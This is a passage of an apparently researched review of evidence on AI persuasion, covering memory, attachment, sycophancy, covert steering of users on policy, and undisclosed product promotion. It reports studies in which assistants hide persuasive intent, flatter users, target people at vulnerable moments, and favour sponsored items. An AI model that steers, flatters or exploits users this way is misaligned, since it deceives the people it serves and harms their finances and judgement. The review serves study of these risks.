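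Two other results are weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. At the end of the study, participants could accept or reject the model's suggestions for new uses of a household object. The memory group accepted an average of about half a suggestion more than the control group when the suggestions were plausible (p = 0.027), but not when they were impossible. The number of personal details people disclosed also rose faster in the memory group. If that holds up, people tell an assistant more when it remembers what they say, which gives it more to remember. Both findings come from exploratory analyses that weren't corrected for the number of outcomes tested, so they may not replicate.

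The study doesn't settle whether memory helps a persuader, because its model was giving friendly advice and wasn't trying to persuade anyone. Its task didn't require searching the summaries for a weakness. The study also used only five short sessions on set topics, far less contact than the eight months in the loan example, and the model had instructions not to speculate about people beyond what they had told it.

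Engineers are already designing memory systems for persuasion. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system that keeps four kinds of record for each persona it talks to: what happened in past sessions, how trusting and receptive the persona is, which strategies worked, and what concessions the persona made. Before each reply, it retrieves the relevant records and adds them to the model's input. This is close to the feedback loop that Rosenberg warned about, with records that can span years. The paper shows that such a system is easy to specify, but success with personas is not evidence that it would persuade real people.

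No known study has adequately tested on people whether knowing the user makes a model more persuasive. An adequate test would give a model with a persuasive goal people's real chat histories, or a memory built up over months, and compare it with the same model without them. Until then, the claim that an assistant's intimate knowledge of a user makes it much more persuasive is a plausible guess. Giving models demographic profiles has only small effects on persuasion, which is some evidence against the claim but doesn't refute it.

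### Better arguments and easier targets

All of these experiments test whether a model with information about someone can write that person a more persuasive message. A system can also use such information to select whom to approach, and when, without changing the message.

Suppose an assistant has 100,000 users and its deployer earns commission on five-year loans. This week, 2,000 of those users had a car break down. Suppose also that the same sales pitch succeeds with 20% of those 2,000 and 1% of the rest.

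| Who gets the pitch | Pitches | Loans | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100,000 | 1,380 | 1.4% |
| Only people whose car broke down | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |

Knowing the users makes each pitch about 14 times as likely to succeed because the model can choose whom to pitch to, not because the pitch is more persuasive to any particular person. It also spares 98,000 people who would mostly have found the pitch annoying and might have complained. The Levers study couldn't have detected this advantage, because the researchers decided what the model argued about and when, and it had to argue with everyone it was given. Williams and colleagues' models had this advantage, since they learned in training to give harmful encouragement only to gullible simulated users.

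The two uses of knowledge also differ morally, though not always clearly. Mentioning the woman's irregular hours gives her a better argument, whereas waiting until she is ashamed and tired relies on her judging badly. But a loan is also most useful in the week a car breaks down, so good timing alone doesn't prove manipulation. A fairer test is whether she would still want the loan a few days later, with the totals in front of her.

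### What would settle the matter

Researchers could recruit people who have used an assistant for at least six months and are willing to share their stored conversations. A model would then argue for one side of a real but modest choice, such as which of two savings accounts should receive a £50 payment. It would have the same instructions and word limit every time, and chance would decide what it knew about the person:

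- nothing
- a demographic profile
- practical details from the stored conversations, such as income and working hours
- the whole history, including fears and family troubles

Participants would choose straight after the conversation and could change their minds a month later. If practical details produced most of the gain and people kept to their choices, the model would mainly be using memory to find relevant arguments. If the gain appeared only when the model could see people's fears, and many people later switched back, it would look much more like exploitation. The researchers could measure the advantage of timing by letting the model choose the day of the conversation for a random half of the participants whose whole history it had.

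The sample wouldn't need to be enormous. If the outcome were about as noisy as the opinion scores in the Levers study, comparing two groups would take roughly 2,000 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain, and about 8,000 for a 1-point gain. Getting people to share six months of private conversations would probably be harder, and those who agreed might be unusually trusting. An AI company could avoid the recruitment problem by running the experiment on its own users, but it would need to get their informed consent and let outsiders check the results.

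## Whether attachment and reliance increase an assistant's influence

In most experiments, giving a model facts about someone has made it only slightly more persuasive. But months of conversation also change how the user sees the assistant. The woman with the car loan may have come to trust her assistant's accuracy. She may also be fond of it, or open it out of habit whenever she has a decision to make. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, point out that trust in AI isn't a single thing and varies between systems, people and contexts. Trust in accuracy, emotional attachment and habitual reliance could each affect her decision about the loan, but we can infer little about the others from evidence about one.

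A user who trusts an assistant's accuracy may accept claims she can't check, but people still evaluate the reasons an AI system gives. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and others in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when its justifications were bad.

Someone attached to an assistant may confide in it more, spend more time with it, and feel uncomfortable rejecting its suggestions. But people often ignore financial advice from parents they love, and a user who turns to an assistant for comfort may not want its opinion on loans.

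People can rely on an assistant out of habit without trusting or liking it. A user may find it dull and know that it makes mistakes, but still take its first answer because looking elsewhere is inconvenient. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes an extreme form of this reliance, in which people leave it to an AI system to form and uphold their beliefs, and this changes their behaviour and their other beliefs. But many people who rely on an assistant for small decisions, such as what to cook, would not let it make large ones, such as which mortgage to take.

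### Do people act on the advice?

The UK AI Security Institute had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

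These figures probably overstate the model's influence. Participants reported their own behaviour, and some would have done the same thing without any advice. Someone who asks how to sleep better may already be planning to leave their phone in another room.

People followed more than 60% of the advice that software rated as high-stakes, about the same share as for low-stakes advice. Luettgau and colleagues worry that users don't adjust their reliance to the consequences. But nearly all the advice was sound. Reviewers judged only 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful, and a filter kept those from reaching participants. A participant who checked everything carefully would therefore have followed most of the advice too. To detect blind reliance, researchers would have to include some bad but harmless advice, such as an inefficient way to organise a wardrobe, and see who followed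 it.

Giving the model personal information raised the rate at which people followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, perhaps because the advice suited their circumstances better. Varying how actionable or safety-conscious the advice was made no reliable difference. People who received more flattery were more likely to follow the advice, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers didn't vary flattery at random.

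All of this followed a single conversation, so it can't show what a relationship adds. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study, people felt closer to the model, thought it more competent and became more willing to take its advice from session to session. This would fit a growing relationship increasing the model's influence, but everyone had the same number of sessions, so there was no comparison group with less contact. People may have become used to the questionnaire, or the later topics may have suited the model better. Even if contact caused these changes, people may have taken more advice because they thought the model competent, not because they felt close to it.

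### A month with a friendlier model

The best experiment on attachment varied the model's friendliness directly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) built a steering vector for an open Llama model. They could add this set of numbers to the model's internal calculations to make it seek a relationship with the user, or subtract it to make the model colder. The friendliest version joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and expressed interest in getting closer to the user. The coldest was formal and distant.

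For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five randomly assigned versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy, and to talk to a model that either had or lacked access to their earlier conversations. The table shows average differences on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Friendly versions compared with cold ones | Emotional topics compared with policy |
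|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | +0.6 (could be chance) |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |

Friendliness made people feel much better understood but increased their reliance only slightly, and they didn't find the friendly versions more helpful. Emotional topics increased reliance about three times as much as friendliness did. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the model between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. People who had discussed their own troubles probably had more advice to act on than people who had discussed government policy, which may explain some of the 8.6-point difference in reliance.

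Attachment also outlasted enjoyment. In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth this lead had shrunk to 4. Meanwhile, people became sadder when conversations ended, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose access. About 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers associate with dependence. Some would show this pattern by chance, because ratings fluctuate. The randomized comparison between friendly and cold versions is more informative, and it implies about one extra case for every 23 people given a friendly version.

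At the end of the study, participants could spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as in a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, although people weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. A companion app that earned money from the time people spent on it could exploit their reluctance to leave by pleading with them to stay. That would affect when someone closes an app, which is easier to influence than whom they vote for.

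Attachment extends beyond companion apps. A third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. Commercial models are also becoming friendlier. On the experiment's scale from −1 (coldest) to +1 (friendliest), the median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28. Attachment was strongest at 0.5, because the friendliest version put some people off.

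After a month of conversation, people who had talked to the friendly versions were also 4.9 points more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious. A single conversation had no detectable effect, though that group answered a month after talking to the model, by which time any effect could have faded. The change in belief after a month is the closest the experiment comes to showing that a relationship can change people's minds. But the friendly versions expressed emotions and described experiences, which some people would take as evidence of consciousness, so the result doesn't show that fondness for a model makes people believe what it tells them about other subjects.

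### What flattery does to judgement

Sycophancy could build attachment and trust, since people enjoy agreement and may take it as a sign of good judgement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

An earlier version of the paper, from Cheng and colleagues (2025), describes two experiments on the effects of flattery. In one, 804 people read about a dispute in which Reddit readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, followed by an AI reply that either took the narrator's side or agreed with Reddit. When they imagined themselves as the narrator, those who had read the flattering reply felt 2.07 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 1.34 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other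 experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Flattery made them feel 1.03 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to make amends. In both experiments, people trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

The size of these effects depends on the comparison. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the other model in the first experiment had instructions to be critical but polite. The gap of 2.07 points could therefore come from flattery raising people's opinion of themselves, criticism lowering it, or both.

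*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026), which involved some of the same researchers, addressed this problem by adding a neutral model that presented several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment, 1,364 participants either discussed personal decisions with a flattering, neutral or challenging model for three weeks or used no AI. Those who used the flattering model felt more certain of their views than those who used the challenging model, but no more certain than those who used the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation didn't lead participants to blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did.

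Much of flattery's apparent effect on certainty may therefore come from the lack of challenge. That can still do harm, because a man who has treated his sister badly needs someone to point it out. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

Flattery may have stronger effects in politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four models. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the researchers warn that people prefer such chatbots and fail to notice the sycophancy.

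Even a sensible person can become overconfident this way if they misjudge how readily a chatbot agrees. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter. A chatbot will probably support either suspicion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user thinks there is a 50% chance that films are getting longer, and assumes that the chatbot agrees with true ideas twice as often as with false ones. Each time it agrees, the user doubles the odds:

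1 to 1 → 2 to 1 → 4 to 1 → 8 to 1.

A user who starts out 50% confident in an idea is 89% confident after the chatbot agrees with it three times. If the chatbot would have agreed just as readily with the opposite idea, its agreement is no evidence for either, and the user should still be at 50%.

### Fewer second opinions

A friend's second opinion can protect against bad advice, and flattery may make people less inclined to seek one. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal situation with a flattering or neutral model. After talking to the flattering model, people felt more strongly that they had already discussed the matter enough, and they expected to work harder to make someone close to them understand it. The differences were small, at 0.26 and 0.18 standard deviations respectively.

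In the three-week experiment, flattery narrowed the gap between people's inclination to ask the AI and their inclination to ask friends and family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral model. Participants also intended more strongly to follow the flattering model's advice. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70) but spent no less time with other people. Akbulut and colleagues found that people became less comfortable asking others for advice after five days with a model, except in the group whose model had a profile from a survey.

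If these changes grow over months, an assistant could become more influential without becoming more persuasive, because its user would hear fewer objections from other people. The woman's sister, for example, might have noticed that the five-year loan costs £1,020 more. But small changes in people's stated preferences over three weeks don't show that anyone consulted other people less, and nobody knows whether the changes would continue.

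### Strengthening a view and changing it

Sycophancy experiments mostly show people becoming surer of what they already thought. A lender who wants the woman to take the longer loan needs something else, because she may be leaning towards the shorter one. Psychologists who study advice often measure its influence with a simple ratio:

weight = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

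Suppose she guesses that a repair will cost £400, the assistant estimates £600, and she settles on £500. The weight is 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5, so she moved halfway towards the assistant's answer. If the assistant had agreed with her £400 and she had kept to it, the weight would be 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. She might feel more confident, but we would not learn how far she would follow the assistant when it disagreed.

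An assistant could still use agreement to steer someone who has mixed feelings. The woman might write one evening that the total cost worries her, and the next evening that a low monthly payment would be a relief. An assistant that warmly agreed only with the second message would push her towards the five-year loan without contradicting her. This works only if she expresses a thought that the lender wants to encourage, so it wouldn't work on a user who is firmly against borrowing.

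The assistant could instead flatter her for months, then rely on her goodwill when it recommends the loan. This might fail badly, because someone who likes an assistant for agreeing with her may stop liking it when it disagrees. Trust in an assistant's accuracy seems more useful to a manipulator, since the assistant can earn it by disagreeing, as the politician's assistant did by giving an unwelcome warning.

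*Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin et al., 2026) proposes that features a developer can control, such as memory, warmth and agreement, affect how much weight users give to what an assistant tells them. The evidence for each feature is incomplete. Memory didn't make people receptive to advice any faster in Akbulut and colleagues' study. Warmth slightly increased reliance in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, and agreement increased trust in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. None of these researchers measured how far people moved towards an answer they had initially rejected. A direct test would measure the weight users give to advice from eight versions of the assistant, one for each combination of the three features turned on or off. The combinations matter because agreement might carry more weight from an assistant that remembers what it is agreeing with.

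### Delusions linked to chatbots

Morrin and co-authors also note that clinicians have begun to describe patients whose delusions seem closely associated with long chatbot conversations, either in when they began or what they are about. Many more people report milder changes, such as growing conviction or a sense of revelation. Families have also brought lawsuits after the deaths of young users.

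These reports deserve investigation, but an association between chatbot use and delusions could arise in several ways. The chatbot might cause a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. It might worsen a delusion that had already begun, or merely supply its subject, as radio and television have done for earlier patients. Or the illness might come first, leading someone who is sleeping badly and withdrawing from friends to spend all night talking to a chatbot.

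Some users would have psychotic episodes even if chatbots had no effect. Luettgau and colleagues cite an estimate of 800 million users for GPT-4o. If one person in 5,000 had a first psychotic episode each year regardless of technology, that would include 160,000 users, many of whom would have long, strange conversations on record. The study's results show why a comparison group is necessary. Between 6 and 8% of participants developed clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or got noticeably worse, in the weeks after talking to GPT-4o. The rate was about the same among people who had only discussed their hobbies, and without that comparison it would have looked worrying.

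Researchers can't ethically induce delusions, but they could study dated chat logs alongside medical records to find out whether the delusion or the heavy use came first. The logs could also show whether the model introduced the belief or only agreed with it. A company could also give a random half of its users a version less willing to endorse implausible beliefs. If fewer of them became ill than in the other half, that would be good evidence that the ordinary version was contributing to the illness.

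Even then, the finding would mostly be about chatbots agreeing with what users already believe. A chatbot that encourages a man's belief that he has discovered a secret code in the Bible may do him terrible harm, but this doesn't show that it could have made him believe something chosen by someone else.

### Does a relationship make later persuasion stronger?

No published experiment seems to have shown that building a relationship with someone over time makes an assistant more persuasive later. Gausen says that influence accumulates with repeated exposure and that a system might use its rapport with someone to persuade them, but she cites no experiment that tests this. Kirk and colleagues built such relationships and measured attachment, and Ibrahim and colleagues measured whom people wanted to ask for advice. Neither team reports ending its study by having the model argue for an unrelated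 position and measuring whether people who were more attached to it changed their views more.

Such an experiment could start by giving people an assistant to use for two months. They would then receive a message arguing for one side of a question on which few people have firm views, such as which of two similar charities should receive £10. A random half would get the message from their own assistant, and the rest from an assistant with an unfamiliar name. Because the wording would be identical and everyone would have used AI for two months, only the relationship could explain a difference between the groups. As in the proposed test of memory, about 2,000 people would probably be enough to detect a 2-point difference.

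To learn which kind of relationship mattered, the researchers would also have to vary how the assistants behaved during the two months. Some assistants could make occasional harmless mistakes that people would notice, some could be colder, and some could send fewer reminders to use them. The researchers would then test whether the familiar assistant's advantage was larger in one group than in another. Detecting a 2-point difference between two such advantages takes about four times as many people, or 8,000. Some would drop out; in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, 11% didn't finish four weeks.

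A second survey several months later could test whether continued contact keeps a changed opinion from reverting. In the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect had faded by the long follow-up, but the participants had no further contact with the AI.

The three kinds of relationship should have different effects. If trust in accuracy matters most, the familiar assistant should have its largest advantage on factual claims that people can't check. Attachment should help it more when it asks for something as a favour. If habit is the main cause, much of the advantage should disappear when another assistant's answer appears beside the familiar assistant's, because the user no longer has to look for one.

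## Whether hidden steering works in everyday use

Few experiments on AI persuasion let people use an assistant for their own purposes. In November 2026, Kalla, a political scientist who had worked on several of the earlier survey experiments, published one that did. For eight weeks, 3,160 people used chatbots this way, and some of the chatbots secretly argued with them about an economic policy.

Chance decided which of three groups each participant joined:

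- The first group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against the user's existing view of the policy whenever the subject came up naturally. It didn't disclose that it was doing this.
- The second group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The third group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of hidden steering shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 more people in a hundred giving the other answer.

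Because the open conversation in the third group measurably shifted views, the small effect cannot be explained by views on this policy being too firm to change or by the survey being too crude to detect a change.

Kalla's abstract gives these averages without confidence intervals. It also doesn't state which model ran the chatbot, how often the policy came up or how many people dropped out. A rough interval is easy to work out, though. With three equal groups of about 1,050 people and no dropouts, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be

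√(1/1,050 + 1/1,050) ≈ 0.044 standard deviations,

which gives a margin of error of about 0.09. Adjusting for people's earlier attitudes might reduce the margin to 0.06 and put the effect of hidden steering between −0.03 and 0.09. The true effect could therefore be zero, and even the top of this range is only a quarter of the effect of the open conversation.

The comparison somewhat favors open persuasion, because the openly persuasive conversation came at the end and its effect probably had little time to fade. In follow-ups by Hackenburg et al. and Chen et al., 36 to 57% of the effect remained after four or five weeks. If Kalla's effect of 0.36 faded at the same rate, 0.13 to 0.21 would remain, which is still four to six times the effect of the hidden steering.

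### Weak steering or a rare subject

Kalla's chatbot could steer only the people who brought up the policy. Some participants may have spent eight weeks on recipes and cover letters, and they count in the average like everyone else. Roughly,

effect per participant = share who bring up the policy × effect on those who do.

If every participant brought up the subject, the average shift of 0.034 standard deviations means hidden steering hardly works. If only 9.4% did, it shifted those people by 0.034 ÷ 0.094 ≈ 0.36 standard deviations, as much as the open conversation. This resembles the attention problem Tadepalli described in campaigns, except that here the user is already in the conversation but doesn't raise the subject.

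Data on ChatGPT use suggest that people rarely bring up a particular policy. Al Jadeed's *40 مليون رسالة.. ماذا يسأل الناس ChatGPT؟*, an Arabic-language news report, describes a Rutgers University analysis of 3.9 million conversations by about 74,000 people in the United States over a year. That averages about 53 conversations per person, or about eight in eight weeks. The table uses three invented frequencies to show how many people would mention a policy at least once in eight conversations. It also shows how large the effect on those people would have to be to produce Kalla's average.

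| Share of conversations that touch on the policy | People who mention it at least once | Effect on them that would average out to 0.034 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 0.44 |
| 1 in 20 | 34% | 0.10 |
| 1 in 5 | 83% | 0.04 |

If the first row is right, a few hidden remarks persuade people better than a whole conversation of open argument, which is hard to believe. If the policy came up that rarely, the 0.034 is probably mostly noise, and the experiment provides almost no evidence about how steering affects someone who encounters it. Kalla's participants may have used their chatbot much more than once a week, which would raise the share exposed. But interest in politics varies, so one person may have mentioned the policy ten times and nine others never.

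Researchers could settle this with the chatbot's logs. Steering began only after a user had mentioned the policy, so it can't have affected who mentioned the policy. Users who brought it up with the steering chatbot are therefore comparable to those who brought it up with the unmodified one, and the difference between their attitudes is the effect of steering on those exposed to it. Dividing that difference by the average number of mentions gives a rough effect per exposure, although a fifth mention probably adds less than the first.

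Hidden steering may also be weak even when the subject comes up, because the need to stay hidden limits how hard a chatbot can push. A chatbot that has declared its aim can fill a conversation with arguments, but one helping with a grocery budget can fit in only a sentence or two about tariffs before the user wonders why.

Arguing against people's existing views may also be a harder way to influence them than necessary, but the evidence is mixed. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI lowered people's confidence in their views on subjects such as housing and immigration for up to 21 days. The AI was also told to strengthen some people's views, but there was no evidence that it could. If hidden steering works the same way, some of Kalla's participants may have become less sure of an answer they still gave.

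Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. This conclusion is reasonable for a company that waits until its users mention a policy, and the effect per participant is the right figure to use in that case. It applies less well to an assistant that chooses the subject itself, as in a morning news summary. It also doesn't cover the woman with the car loan, who asked about the loan and was certain to read the assistant's answer.

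### When everyone discusses the subject

Researchers can remove the doubt about exposure by assigning the topic. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), American voters discussed an assigned policy issue with a language model. On average, they moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's measured position.

That average combines two very different results. Models instructed to argue one side shifted attitudes by more than 10 points relative to models that conversed naturally. The models that conversed naturally had no detectable effect, and the confidence interval excluded even the smallest effect the researchers had registered in advance as meaningful.

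The lack of an effect is surprising because the same paper found a clear political lean in the models. The researchers gave 43 models questions from a large American election survey and told them to answer as voters. Every model they placed on the resulting scale fell on the Democratic side. On individual issues, about half of the models' positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's. In the three model families where they could compare versions from before and after post-training, most of the lean appeared after post-training.

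Those positions came from one-word answers such as "Support" or "Oppose". Someone who asks an assistant about gun control usually gets several paragraphs, and may never find out what its one-word answer would have been. An audit that finds a political lean in a model's survey answers is therefore poor evidence that the model influences its users.

The 10-point effect makes it more plausible that the rarity of the subject explains Kalla's result, since steering had a large effect when everyone discussed the policy. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that argues one side for a whole conversation is hardly subtle, even if the user hasn't been told about its instructions. The effect was also smaller when a model argued against the voter's party, and Kalla's chatbot always argued against the user's view.

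### Slanted writing assistants

A writing assistant can steer people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their posts, which 500 other people judged, leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

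A later study in *Science Advances*, by a team that included some of the same researchers, used more contentious subjects. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports that about 2,500 people wrote with an assistant that leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights for convicts. On each issue, people's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. The assistant had more influence than similar suggestions presented as static text, so the effect doesn't come only from reading the arguments.

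The researchers also warned some participants about the bias, either before or after the task, but the warnings didn't reduce the change in attitudes. This suggests that a slanted assistant can change people's attitudes even when they know about the slant. Companies may still have a commercial reason to hide it, because people who learn that an assistant is slanted might choose another one.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation of how slanted suggestions work. People who write alone search their memory for ideas, but people with an opinionated assistant instead evaluate and build on the ideas it presents. They can reject any suggestion, but they may never think of the points they would have made without the assistant. The omitted loan totals pose the same problem, because the woman can judge only what the assistant shows her.

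These results don't contradict Kalla's. Everyone in the writing experiments had to write about the chosen issue, and Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people straight after they had defended a position in their own words, which may itself be persuasive. Few people write essays about the death penalty in ordinary life. But an assistant built into an email program handles a lot of everyday writing, and it would have more opportunities to slant that writing towards a product or an employer than to slant it on capital punishment.

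### Promoting products without disclosure

The largest effects of hidden steering come from shopping. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive from a large catalogue, using either a traditional search engine or a conversational assistant running on one of five frontier models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, without participants' knowledge.

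Among people whose assistant tried to persuade them, 61.2% chose a sponsored book. With sponsored placement in the search engine, 22.4% did. Someone who picked at random would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time, so

search engine: 22.4 − 20 = 2.4 points above chance

assistant: 61.2 − 20 = 41.2 points above chance.

Most participants didn't notice the steering. When the assistant was told to conceal its intent, their accuracy in detecting the promotion was below 10%. Labelling the books as "Sponsored" didn't significantly reduce the effect, which again suggests that the assistant's persuasiveness didn't depend on secrecy.

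Several differences could explain why steering worked so much better here than in Kalla's experiment. Everyone wanted to choose a book, so the subject always came up. Few people have a settled view about most of the books in a large catalogue, and the assistant controlled which ones participants heard about. Participants also gave up little by taking its suggestion, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random and those books were on average as good as the others. A participant who followed the advice may have been happy with the book.

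The car loan falls between the two experiments. It resembles the book experiment in that the woman has asked for advice and has no firm opinion about how long a loan should run. But she has much more reason to check the advice, because £1,020 is at stake rather than a slightly duller novel, and she can do the arithmetic if she thinks of it.

### One percentage point of 50 million users

A small effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. If an assistant with 50 million users shifts their answers by one percentage point, then

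50,000,000 × 0.01 = 500,000 changed answers.

This figure holds only if the one-point effect is real. With groups of about 1,050, the margin of error on Kalla's yes-or-no question would be roughly 3 points, even after adjusting for earlier answers. Applying the same multiplication across that margin would give anything from 1 million changes in the unintended direction to 2 million in the intended one.

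It also requires all the changes to go in the same direction. In Kalla's experiment they didn't, because his chatbot gave supporters of the policy arguments against it and opponents arguments for it. If 30 million of the 50 million users support a policy, 20 million oppose it, and 1% of each group switches sides, 300,000 supporters become opponents and 200,000 opponents become supporters. The policy loses 100,000 supporters overall, or 0.2% of users. If the users had been evenly split, the number of supporters wouldn't have changed.

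A company that wanted the policy to pass would steer only the 20 million opponents, because the supporters already give the answer it wants. It would gain 200,000 supporters. To gain 500,000, it would need to steer 50 million opponents. People can also change their answer to a policy question without changing their vote. If each new supporter did mean one more vote, 200,000 spread evenly over the 50 American states would be 4,000 in each, enough to decide only a very close race.

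For hidden steering to work on people who use several assistants, all of the assistants would have to push the same way. The models in Aldahoul and colleagues' study do lean the same way in their survey answers, but they had no detectable influence when they conversed naturally. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested several systems in 7,500 scripted conversations, in which the users were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. The systems behaved very differently from one another on contested subjects such as abortion and Catalan independence, so a user might get agreement from one assistant and argument or silence from another. Their political biases also depended on the user's political identity.

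The Princeton researchers who audited ChatGPT during the midterms repeated their test a week after the election, with 167 people in five states. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that answers leaned slightly more towards the user's own party when ChatGPT could use its memory of the user. The difference was 0.08 standard deviations and could be chance (p = 0.07). If it is real, ordinary personalisation nudges people towards what they already think, which is the opposite of what Kalla's chatbot did. These nudges to Democrats and Republicans would largely cancel out in a national total, but they could leave the two sides further apart.

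The audit did find one tendency that favoured a single party. When people named a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked whom they should have voted for, ChatGPT named a candidate as the better match in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat. Before the election it had done so in 2 of 576. Naming the candidate whose platform fits a stated priority may be a correct answer, so this isn't evidence of steering. The increase does show that an assistant can start recommending candidates more often within weeks.

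### Personal advice, newer models and longer use

Kalla tested steering on one economic policy, which people already had views on and many may never have brought up themselves. Health comes up much more often. In the Rutgers data, 22% of the conversations that could be analysed were about health, and at that rate 86% of people would raise it at least once in eight conversations. Emotional support was the largest category within health, at 20%. A company trying to steer people towards a particular supplement or therapy would therefore have far more chances than Kalla's chatbot did, though nobody has shown that users would follow its recommendations.

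Some evidence on financial decisions comes from *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026), which surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026. It randomly assigned them to see the actual past inflation rate, talk to an AI assistant for up to five minutes, do both, or do neither. People mostly asked the assistant about their household budgets, and it generally advised them to cut back. The conversation changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but it left their uncertainty, their explanations of inflation and their grasp of economic concepts largely unchanged.

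The assistant in that study had no hidden aim, so its results show the influence of ordinary advice. They also show that advice can change what people do with their money without changing their beliefs about the economy, an effect that an attitude survey like Kalla's would not detect. Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments, which gave a model a covert goal, also had their strongest effects in finance and their weakest in health, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending*. Those experiments used single conversations on assigned subjects, a weakness they share with the survey experiments.

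A more persuasive model would probably make hidden steering somewhat stronger, but doubling Kalla's effect of 0.034 would only bring it to 0.068. Capability could matter more by exposing people to steering more often. An assistant that manages someone's calendar, reads their mail and suggests what to do next has many reasons to bring up a subject without being asked.

Longer use could add a lot or very little, depending on how quickly the effects fade. If each eight weeks added another 0.034 and none of it faded, a year of steering would shift attitudes by

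0.034 × 52/8 ≈ 0.22 standard deviations.

If instead only 40% of any shift remained after a month, as with open persuasion, the effect would level off at about 0.04. This figure is more realistic for subjects on which people keep hearing other views, though the earlier figure might be closer for subjects they discuss only with the assistant. Neither calculation allows for the possibility that trust grows over a year and makes each remark more persuasive.

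## Whether AI can move people to harmful beliefs and choices

Experiments on policy opinion provide little evidence about whether a model could persuade people to believe a falsehood or make a choice that leaves them worse off. Someone who comes to support a rail subsidy after talking to a chatbot may have heard good arguments for it. The change does not harm them, and no fact shows that they are mistaken. A persuader arguing for a falsehood has fewer true arguments to use, and people may think harder when their own money or health is at stake.

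A model's effect on people's opinions is a poor predictor of its effect on their actions, even harmless ones. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to change the attitudes and behaviour of 14,779 people, who could sign real petitions and give money to charity. The models changed behaviour, but the researchers found no evidence of a correlation between their effects on attitudes and on behaviour. Knowing that a model shifts opinions by 10 points therefore doesn't tell a developer how many people it could persuade to take out a bad loan.

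### The Google DeepMind experiments

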